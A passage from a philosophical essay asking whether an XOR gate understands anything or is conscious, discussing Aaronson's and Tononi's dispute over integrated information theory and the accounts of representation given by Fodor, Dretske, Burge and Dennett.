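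XOR gates produce particularly high Φ. Virmani and Nagaraj found that three XOR gates have an average Φ of 3.0, while three AND gates wired the same way average 0.277. These averages cover all eight states, although the XOR circuit can't enter four of them by itself. In the other four its Φ is 1.875, far above the AND circuit's highest value of 0.5. In one of those four states, all three gates are off and will stay off. Oizumi and colleagues accept that an inactive system can be conscious, because Φ depends on how its parts would respond to a change.

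According to the theory, a single XOR gate isn't conscious, because it can't be divided into parts. Nor is a half adder or a parity circuit of any length, because signals pass through it in only one direction. Oizumi and colleagues show that a one-way circuit can give the same outputs as a conscious one over several time steps while having a Φ of zero. For a similar reason, Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, hold that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing". Leyton-Brown and Shoham judge understanding by behaviour alone, but in this theory behaviour doesn't determine whether something is conscious.

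The theory also separates whether a system is conscious from whether its experience is about anything. Oizumi and colleagues describe a light detector that has a Φ of 1 and two parts that affect each other. They say it is minimally conscious, but that its experience can't mean "light", because a temperature sensor with the same internal wiring would have the same experience.

### Aaronson's objection

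Aaronson thought that a theory of consciousness should agree with common sense wherever common sense gives a clear answer. He didn't mind a theory giving a light detector a little consciousness, but he objected in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that very simple systems can have as much Φ as we like.

He used a simplified version of Φ. To calculate it, he divided a system into two parts, held the inputs from the first part fixed, chose the inputs from the second at random, and measured how many bits of uncertainty this produced in the first part's outputs. He then did the same in the other direction and added the two numbers. Φ is the smallest sum that any division gives, with an adjustment for divisions into unequal parts.

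XOR gates do well on this measure because neither input alone gives any information about the output. An XOR gate with one input from each half always transmits a full bit from the other half, while an AND gate transmits nothing when the input from its own half is 0.

Aaronson's main example was a calculation used in error-correcting codes, such as those that help a DVD player read a disc. It only works out the values of a polynomial, taking n numbers and producing n new ones so that every group of outputs depends as much as possible on every group of inputs. He said that with n at about 10¹⁴, its Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for the human brain.

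In a physical circuit, each gate connects to only a few others. Aaronson answered that a circuit can still have a very large Φ with about three wires per gate, as long as every group of gates connects to a larger group on the other side. Mathematicians call such a network an expander, and he suggested XOR gates as one way to build it. "The brain might be an expander," he wrote, "but not every expander is a brain." Signals in these examples travel only one way, so the circuits would have no Φ in the 2014 version of the theory, but he pointed out that we can feed the outputs back in as inputs.

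### Why Tononi accepted the conscious grid

Tononi sent a 14-page reply, which Aaronson published and answered. Tononi set aside the differences between versions of Φ and agreed that a large expander made of XOR gates is conscious. He added that the expander was unnecessary, because a flat square grid of XOR gates would also be conscious. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) used the grid as a simpler counterexample than his own.

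Aaronson estimated that a square grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n. If we cut a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 gates down the middle, we break about 1,000 connections. If we put the same gates in a single row, we can separate the two halves by breaking the connection at one point, so Φ stays small however long the row is. We can make the grid's Φ as large as we like by adding gates, though we need four times as many to double it.

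Tononi rejected the appeal to common sense. As Aaronson summarises his argument, people found it obvious for millennia that the Sun goes round the Earth, and science exists partly to correct such beliefs. Tononi wanted to test the theory against facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex, yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. Removing the cortex eliminates consciousness. The theory can explain this difference because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another and so seem poorly suited to integrating information.

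Tononi also tried to make a conscious grid seem less strange. When you look at a blank wall, he wrote, you are aware of many locations at once and of the distances and directions between them. He thought a grid's causal connections could give it this experience of space, whether its elements are on or off. Aaronson replied that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall does not. He also asked why a row of gates should have almost no experience, since a rope, like a wall, looks structured to a viewer.

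One reader suggested a better version of Tononi's argument, in which the parts of the brain associated with such experiences are roughly like grids. If so, that would be some reason to take seriously the idea that the grid is conscious. But we would also need evidence that those parts can produce the experience without the rest of the brain.

### Can a clear case overrule a theory?

Aaronson answered that clear cases help to fix what a word means. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would replace the thermometer, because the word "heat" gets part of its meaning from such comparisons. Physicists could redefine heat in terms of molecular motion because boiling water still counted as hotter than ice under the new definition. In the same way, Aaronson said, we use "conscious" to mean something that people are and walls are not. A theory's results for fish or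 fetuses might surprise us, but if it implies that a grid is more conscious than a person, it is measuring something other than consciousness.

In a comment on the post, Adam McKenty pointed out that we can feel heat in many things, while each person directly observes consciousness only in themselves. He imagined people who could feel heat only in an electric kettle. They would probably decide that a frying pan could never be hot, because it has no plug or switch. Aaronson agreed with the point but said that heat should be compared with the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. This reply doesn't help him much against Tononi, whose theory implies that those signs are unreliable.

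Aaronson's better argument is that Tononi used a double standard. Tononi counted the theory's low Φ for the cerebellum as a success. But the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that it can't report. If we can assume that it doesn't, Aaronson asked, why can't we assume that a mesh of XOR gates isn't conscious either? In a later post, *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson asked more generally whether we may test a theory's axioms by comparing their consequences with what we already believed. He complained that Tononi did this when the result suited him.

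Another commenter, Matt, partly defended Tononi. He argued that the theory predicts which parts of the brain belong to the consciousness that can speak, and that we can test this by asking people who have lost their cerebellum whether anything has changed. That test doesn't depend on whether the cerebellum has a separate consciousness. The defence works for predictions about where one person's consciousness begins and ends, but it doesn't support the claim that everything with a high Φ is conscious, which Tononi needs to conclude that the grid is conscious.

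### When should the theory win?

People sometimes reclassify clear cases because of a theory. Before Copernicus, astronomers used "planet" for the lights that wander among the stars, including the Sun and the Moon. The Sun was a clear case of a planet, and the Earth clearly wasn't one. Copernicus's theory implied the opposite in both cases, and astronomers eventually changed how they used the word. So Aaronson is wrong if he means that a theory can never change how we classify clear cases.

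But astronomers had good reasons to change their minds. The new theory still counted Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn as planets, and it explained why they sometimes seem to move backwards. It also explained why the Earth seems to stand still, since we move along with it. And it fitted observations anyone with a telescope could check, such as the full set of phases that Galileo saw on Venus.

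Integrated information theory can do some of this. It implies that people who are awake are conscious, as we already believe, and it can explain why a grid doesn't seem conscious, since we usually judge consciousness by behaviour and a grid does very little. But it has no equivalent of the phases of Venus. The grid can't report an experience, and nobody has proposed a measurement of the grid whose result would depend on whether it has one. The evidence from brains doesn't make up for this. Cerullo argues in *The Problem with Phi* that a rival theory based on a trivial property could explain that evidence just as well.

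Researchers still disagree about the theory. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) presented a new version shortly after more than a hundred researchers had signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. In 2025, an experiment that supporters of IIT had planned with supporters of a rival theory contradicted some predictions of both. The experiment studied human brains, so it couldn't have shown whether a grid is conscious.

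It is also unclear what the theory claims about the grid. If the grid's Φ is ten times your brain's, the theory implies that it has ten times your "amount" of consciousness. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, asks what that could mean. People who accept this implication can't yet say what the grid has ten times as much of, whereas people who accept that the Earth moves can give its speed and direction.

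For now, I think it is reasonable to count the grid against the theory, though that could change if the theory made successful predictions that its rivals didn't. The grid only gives us a reason to deny that a high Φ is sufficient for consciousness, and Aaronson accepts that it might be necessary. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, suggests that the formula for Φ may be a poor measure of integrated information. If so, consciousness might still depend on integrated information, and a better measure might give the grid a low score.

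It seems safer to say that an XOR gate understands nothing than to say that the grid isn't conscious. McKenty's kettle argument works because each of us directly observes consciousness in only one case. But teachers see many pupils who understand addition and many who don't, and they can tell them apart by asking for an explanation or setting a new kind of problem. Anyone who says that the gate understands XOR should be able to tell us what we would observe only if it did. Searle would say that this makes understanding seem easier to observe than it is, because the man in his room could pass every test in Chinese without the words meaning anything to him. If he is right, we know less about other people's understanding than teachers suppose, and the kettle argument applies to understanding too.

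## Where has the line been drawn, and does any line hold?

If you say that a person understands something and an XOR gate doesn't, you have drawn a line between them, even if you haven't said where it is. Philosophers have proposed several places for it. Most of them were writing about representation, belief or perception, not understanding, so a gate that fails their conditions may be ruled out, but meeting them wouldn't show that it understands. For example, if understanding requires representing something, a device that doesn't represent anything can't understand anything. But a device that does represent something, such as the temperature of a room, may still not understand it.

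### Paramecia and crumpled shirts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained people's behaviour by representations inside them, and critics asked which other things have such representations. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, describes the worry that without a principled place to stop, we would have no good reason to deny representations even to paper clips. Fodor had already addressed this worry in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986) by looking at which properties a creature can respond to.

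A paramecium is a single-celled creature that swims away from bright light. Light intensity appears in physical laws, so Fodor thought that a law connecting intensity with movement could explain the swimming. People also respond to properties that appear in no law of nature. For example, they see that a shirt is crumpled and iron it, but no law applies to crumpled shirts as such, because they differ in weight, colour, shape and material.

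*Semantic properties and the computational model of mind* (Campbell, 1990) sets out Fodor's explanation. Light from a crumpled shirt puts a man's senses into certain states, from which he infers that the shirt is crumpled. He irons it because he thinks it is crumpled. No law connects crumpled shirts with ironing, but a law could connect *thinking* that one sees a crumpled shirt with ironing. Fodor therefore held that a creature has representations if, and only if, it can respond to properties that don't appear in any law.

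An XOR gate responds to voltages, which appear in physical laws, so it fails. The gate in the door alarm, which sounds a buzzer if exactly one of two doors is open, is a less clear case. Being an open door seems much like being a crumpled shirt, because doors can be wooden or steel, hinged or sliding. The natural reply is that the device really responds to whether a magnet on each door is close to a switch on its frame. But we could also say that the man with the iron really responds to patterns of light. Campbell raises the same difficulty about paramecia, asking why we shouldn't say that they respond to the sun and mistake a lamp for it. The sun as such doesn't appear in any law, since another star with the same mass and output would have the same effects.

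Fodor suggested three signs that a creature is responding to crumpledness and not just to light. It may say that a shirt is crumpled. Its behaviour may correlate more closely with crumpledness than with any set of physical properties. And other creatures may behave differently in front of the same shirt because they know different things. Campbell objects that we can't use these signs without already assuming that the creature has representations. This seems too strong for the second sign, because we can measure how often someone irons crumpled shirts without deciding whether he has representations. But Campbell also points out that any behaviour correlates with many properties at once. If someone calls for help at every accident, and also at every film stunt because he mistakes it for an accident, his calls correlate more closely with "accidents or stunts" than with accidents.

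Reliable detectors are the hardest case for Fodor. Campbell says that if a machine gave a certain output when and only when a crumpled shirt was nearby, there would be a lawlike connection between crumpled shirts and the output, so crumpledness would not be the kind of property Fodor's test requires. By this reasoning, no perfect detector can pass. A parity circuit with 20 inputs gives the same output for 524,288 different patterns of voltage, which have little in common except that the number of high inputs is odd. Because its output is always correct, the circuit fails the test. A program that sorts photographs and sometimes labels a pillowcase as a shirt has a better chance of passing. Fodor could say that the program responds only to collars and folds, but people presumably recognize shirts by collars and folds too.

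### The power to be wrong

Dretske thought that the ability to make mistakes is important, though it seems odd to count reliability against a device. He began with a notion of information that leaves no room for mistakes. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he wrote that a signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal, and would be lower without it.

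An XOR gate carries information in this sense. If the four input pairs are equally likely, the inputs differ with probability ½, and a high output raises this to 1. The output doesn't carry the information that the second input is low, because that probability stays at ½. But Dretske takes account of what the receiver already knows, so for an engineer who knows that the first input is high, the same output does carry the information that the second is low.

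He requires a probability of exactly 1 partly because he finds any lower threshold arbitrary. If you draw a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, and he sees no reason to say that you have the information that it is. Under this requirement, information can't be false. Tracks in the snow and fuel gauge readings can carry information, but they don't have beliefs, and a theory of belief has to explain how beliefs can be wrong. Egan quotes his later argument that only a system that can get things wrong has "something approximating meaning" when it gets them right.

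Dretske added functions to his account to allow for mistakes. Feser (2010) explains the idea with a faulty doorbell. When it rings by itself, we still take the ring to mean that somebody has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to signal that. People gave the bell its function, but biological needs might supply others. Dretske's example is a marine bacterium with tiny magnets inside it. In the northern hemisphere, these line the bacterium up with the Earth's magnetic field, which slopes downwards, so it swims away from the oxygen near the surface, which would kill it. A bar magnet held above the water can draw the bacterium up into that oxygen and kill it.

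If the function of the bacterium's magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen, their indication was false. If their function is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field around them, they worked perfectly and the bacterium was unlucky. The bacterium's need for water without oxygen doesn't determine which description is correct.

Dretske's account of belief relies on learning. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) explains the account by separating two questions about behaviour. Suppose a thermostat opens a friend's garage door on a hot day. We can ask what triggered the thermostat. Heat bent a metal strip, which closed a circuit. We can also ask why the thermostat controls the garage door instead of the furnace. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather.

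A rat gets food for pressing a lever only while a light is on. Some state of its brain indicates that the light is on, and this state gradually comes to cause pressing. It gains this control because it indicates the light, since otherwise pressing would not have brought food. Dretske concludes that the state now has the function of indicating the light and is at least a primitive belief. A thermostat's metal strip also controls the furnace because it indicates temperature, but only because an engineer knew that it did and wired it up accordingly.

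The XOR gate fails for the same reason as the thermostat. A network that has learned 20-bit parity from examples seems to pass. Training gave certain states control over its output because they depended on whether the number of 1s was odd. The rat had its indicator before training, whereas the network's training also had to create one, but that difference doesn't seem to count against the network. A better objection is that the rat wants the food, whereas a right answer brings the network nothing that matters to it. Dretske held that symbols must matter to whatever uses them. If he insists on this, learning alone isn't enough, and the network is excluded because it has no wants.

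The learning condition is too generous because it would credit a network with a primitive belief for learning XOR from four examples, which takes only two hidden units, even though a single gate could replace the network. It may also be too strict. A newly hatched turtle crawls towards the bright horizon over the sea without having learned to, so under this condition it has no belief about where the light is. Lockery and Stich find that Dretske's account fits what biologists know about conditioning but leaves out necessary features of human representation, so a device that meets the learning condition may still be far from understanding anything.

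### White paper in the shade

The philosopher Tyler Burge thought that accounts like Dretske's credit far too many things with representation. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argued that representation of the world begins with perception, and that perceptual constancy distinguishes perception from mere sensitivity. Perceptual constancy is the ability to perceive a property as the same even when its effects on the senses change. For example, a plate looks round from the side even though its image in the eye is an ellipse.

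Constancy is hard to achieve in colour vision, for example, because the light reaching the eye from a surface depends on both how much light falls on it and what share it reflects. If 100 units fall on white paper indoors and it reflects 80%, it sends out 80. If 2,000 units fall on coal in the sun and it reflects 5%, it sends out 100. The coal sends more light to the eye than the paper, yet we see the coal as black and the paper as white. To do this, the visual system must somehow separate the effect of the surface from that of the lighting.

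Burge drew the line at constancy because it separates what is out in the world from what happens at the surface of the body. A thermostat can't do this, because it responds to its warm strip in the same way whether the heat comes from a candle held under it or from a warm room. Burge denied that single-celled creatures perceive anything, but thought that some insects and spiders do.

The XOR gate has no senses, but it does something a little like constancy. Suppose a fault reverses both of its inputs, so that each 0 becomes a 1 and each 1 becomes a 0. The output stays the same, because two digits that differed before the fault still differ after it. If c is 1 when there is a fault and 0 when there isn't, then

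(a XOR c) XOR (b XOR c) = a XOR b.

Burge could answer that the gate loses information about the disturbance, while a perceiver can take account of it. You can see both that the paper is white and that it is in the shade, but you can't tell from the gate's output whether the inputs were 0 and 1 or 1 and 0.

A phone camera is harder to exclude. Its automatic white balance estimates the colour of the light and corrects the picture, so paper looks white both under a yellowish lamp and in daylight. Burge treated perception as something that belongs to a whole individual and serves that individual's activities, and the camera corrects colour for its owner. That may be a good reason to exclude the camera, but it relies on more than constancy. The constancy condition is also little help in judging understanding without perception. A program trained only on text has no senses, so Burge could deny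 that it perceives anything and leave open whether it understands arithmetic.

### A thermostat with more and more connections

Fodor, Dretske and Burge each looked for a feature that simple devices lack, but Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that thermostats and people differ only in degree. For him, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. He saw that everything might have beliefs by this test. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as we would expect if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He excludes it because we already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs to match. The XOR gate is in much the same position, since we need its truth table to know what it supposedly wants.

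Dennett then asks what a thermostat's beliefs could be about. It has no concept of a boiler, so its wiring doesn't justify saying that it believes the boiler is off. The wiring justifies only something like "the A is too F, so do K", because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment. So he imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so that they can tell it they are cold. It learns enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing.

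Each addition to a thermostat reduces the number of other jobs it could do without internal changes. A thermostat that recognises shivering people can't easily control a train. Eventually only one interpretation fits in practice, although others remain possible in principle. Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room, though he finds "no magic moment" in the transition.

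He credits McCarthy with a useful comparison to codes, and we can put rough numbers on it. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to do this, or 2⁸⁸. English is so predictable that each letter of a message rules out most of the remaining keys, leaving about 2^(88 − 3.2n) after n letters:

| Letters in the message | Keys that give plausible English |
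|---|---|
| 10 | about 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | about 17 million |
| 27 | about 3 |
| 40 | only the right one |

Each letter cuts the number of possible keys to roughly a ninth, and no single letter makes the message readable. But a message with 10 letters is still very different from one with 40.

Like a very short message, an XOR gate can be interpreted in many ways. Its states could represent doors, lamps, coins or votes, and its output could mean either "different" or "the same". Nothing that responds to its surroundings fails Dennett's condition more badly.

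Abstract subjects are a problem for this condition. Arithmetic applies to tanks, trains and everything else we can count, so it seems wrong to fault a half adder because it could be counting anything. Nobody thinks a pupil understands addition less well because she can use it on both apples and pears. Dennett could reply that the pupil knows which fruit she is adding and would notice if we swapped them, while the half adder would work as before.

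Dennett thinks that simple devices differ from complicated ones only in degree, and that the same principles apply to interpreting both. But he says the difference in degree is so great that knowing how a thermostat works gives us very little basis for understanding how a person does. Adding even a tenth more inputs or possible actions tends to make a design many times more complex, and brains must have some compact way of handling this complexity that thermostats don't need.

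### What do people mean by "understand"?

None of these conditions came from a study of the word "understand". In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues review how philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists use the word, and find two main families of accounts. On model-based accounts, understanding something means having the right internal structure, such as a representation of how one quantity depends on another. On ability-based accounts, it means performing well. Either kind of account can also require a suitable history or certain conscious experiences.

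Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION multiplies half the acceleration due to gravity by the square of the time, and gets only 76% right because it ignores air resistance. A scientist who thinks understanding is the same thing as good test results will say that LOOK-UP understands falling better. One who thinks test results are only evidence of something inside the program can prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance. Both scientists accept the same results, so running the test again won't settle their disagreement.

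New questions can distinguish EQUATION from LOOK-UP, because EQUATION can answer for times that LOOK-UP doesn't list. There are no new questions for XOR, so this test can't show whether a device contains a rule or a table. Chen and colleagues mention another ability, answering questions about what would happen if things were different, that does separate the gate from a person. Someone who understands a staircase lamp with two switches can tell you, without touching either switch, what would happen if you moved one, while the circuit gives an answer only when somebody moves it.

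The review reports little evidence about how people apply the word "understand". Some research suggests that people attribute experiences to AI systems, and that this affects whether they credit the systems with understanding. People also value sympathetic messages less when they find out that a machine wrote them. That finding concerns value more than understanding, but it shows that people care about something besides the words they receive. If people judge understanding partly by whether a thing seems to have experiences, they will deny that a logic gate understands anything, however well it performs. This would explain why it seems so obvious that the gate understands nothing, but it wouldn't show that understanding requires experience.

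### Five devices compared

This table applies six conditions to five devices. The parity network in it learned a general rule for 20 inputs from half of the possible cases.

| Condition | XOR gate | Thermostat | Half adder | Calculator | Trained parity network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives right answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes |
| Uses a rule shorter than a table of answers | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
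| Responds to properties that no law mentions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Learned its responses | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Has perceptual constancy | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fits few interpretations | No | No | No | Partly | No |

The second row's result is surprising because a digital thermostat replaces a table with a shorter rule and a half adder doesn't, even though people are more likely to say that the half adder does something intelligent. A thermostat that distinguishes 256 temperatures could store a table of 256 bits, one for each temperature, but naming the temperature at which it switches on takes only 8 bits. The half adder's table has four rows of two output digits, or 8 bits, and naming its two gates also takes 8 bits.

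The calculator gets "partly" in the last row because any reinterpretation of its numerals has to keep all four operations correct, which rules out most alternatives. But its sums could still be about anything countable.

The XOR gate and the half adder meet only one of the conditions, giving right answers. The thermostat differs from the gate in having a rule shorter than a table, and the parity network differs from the calculator in having learned. Fodor's and Burge's conditions don't separate any of the five systems, because they were meant to distinguish simpler living things from more complicated ones.

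The agreement that the gate fails counts for less than it seems to, because philosophers designed these conditions to exclude trivial devices. Fodor, for example, set out to exclude paramecia and thermostats, and would have looked for another condition if his had let them in. The conditions give different reasons for excluding the gate, and those reasons have different consequences for larger machines. A trained network may succeed if the gate fails because it never learned anything, but not if the gate fails because it has no senses.

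### One gate at a time

If a single gate clearly understands nothing, the series argument seems to show that no computer understands anything either, because adding one more gate never seems to produce understanding.

The same reasoning about neurons would imply that people understand nothing. Searle could say that gates differ from neurons, but he would need a reason specific to gates, because the smallness of each step doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding.

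A single gate can add a distinct ability, as when adding an AND gate turns an XOR gate into a half adder. Most gates in a computer don't do this, which helps explain why nobody can name the one that brings understanding. But that doesn't show that the two ends of the series are alike, just as the lack of an exact first moment of daylight doesn't show that noon is as dark as midnight.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with arguments of this kind. Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), defended the view that vague words have sharp boundaries which we can't know. On this view, there is some number of hairs with which a man is not bald, but with one fewer he would be. Similarly, adding one particular gate in the series, perhaps the 41,203,118th, would make the machine understand. This keeps logic simple, since each system either understands or doesn't, and the premise of the series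 argument is false at exactly one step. But it is hard to believe that the way people use "understand" picks out one gate among millions, and the view doesn't help us find it.

We could say instead that understanding comes in degrees. Suppose it rises evenly from 0 to 1 as we add a billion gates. Each gate adds a billionth, so "this gate makes no difference" is very nearly true every time. In the argument, we treat it as exactly true a billion times, and the small errors add up to the whole difference in understanding between the first machine and the last.

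People apply different standards for understanding in different settings. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Earth goes round the Sun because the Sun's gravity keeps it there. In a classroom we would say that the child understands why. In an astrophysics seminar we might not, but only because the standard is higher. Wei's logic has a level of understanding for each standard, and ideal understanding means meeting all of them. The series argument may appeal to readers partly because their standards shift, since it is easy to think of a pocket calculator at the first step and a mathematician at the last.

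But a single scale needs a single measure, and Chen and colleagues describe several. On a model-based account, deeper understanding means having more basic principles, as Newton's laws are more basic than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which we can derive from Newton's. On an ability-based account, it means doing things better or doing more things. If history matters, someone who has handled strawberries may understand them better than someone who has only read about them. These measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, as they do with LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

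This favours the remaining response, which is to treat understanding as several separate capacities, as Sloman does. Some of these appear with a single gate, such as the ability to carry out conditional instructions, while others change gradually, such as how many interpretations a system rules out. We can then answer the series argument by saying what each group of gates allows the machine to do. Keller and Eisenmann point out that the hardware under a language model consists of gates that follow easily understood rules, yet researchers often fail to predict from the model's design, training data and training objective what it will be able to do. So we have to look for the capacities in the finished system rather than in individual gates.

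On this view, each proposed line can mark where some capacity begins, but none has a good claim to be *the* line for understanding. Constancy may mark where perception begins, and learning may mark where a creature first has its own standard for what counts as a mistake. Searle would still object that a list of capacities leaves out whether anything means something to the machine.

### A very small amount, or none?

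Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition of understanding considers only answers, so by that definition an XOR gate understands XOR perfectly. By a definition that requires a rule shorter than a table, it doesn't understand XOR at all. Someone who thinks that understanding comes in degrees might instead say that the gate has a very small amount of it, but this confuses how much of a subject is understood with how large the subject is. A chess beginner who knows only how the knight moves understands a little of a large subject, while the gate answers every question about a tiny subject correctly.

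Understanding can come in degrees without everything having some of it, just as runners differ in speed but a stone isn't a very slow runner. In Wei's logic, even the lowest level of understanding a fact requires having an explanation of it, not just knowing it. The child with the story about gravity reaches that level. The gate has no explanation of why its inputs differ, so it isn't on the scale.

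We could choose a more generous scale. Dennett allows that a thermostat's state has a meaning "of a sort", and we could say the same of the gate, because its output depends on its inputs, whereas a lectern does nothing. But everybody already agrees about that difference. If "a very small amount of understanding" means only that the gate responds to its inputs, then someone who says it has a very small amount and someone who says it has none expect the same outputs, faults and repairs, and disagree only about where to put zero on the scale.

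The difference between a trace of understanding and none would be real if understanding required experience. A very faint pain is not the same as no pain, even if nobody else can tell them apart, and the same would be true of a faint experience of grasping that two things differ. Someone who credits the gate with a trace of understanding in this sense is claiming that it has such an experience, and the truth table gives no reason to believe that.
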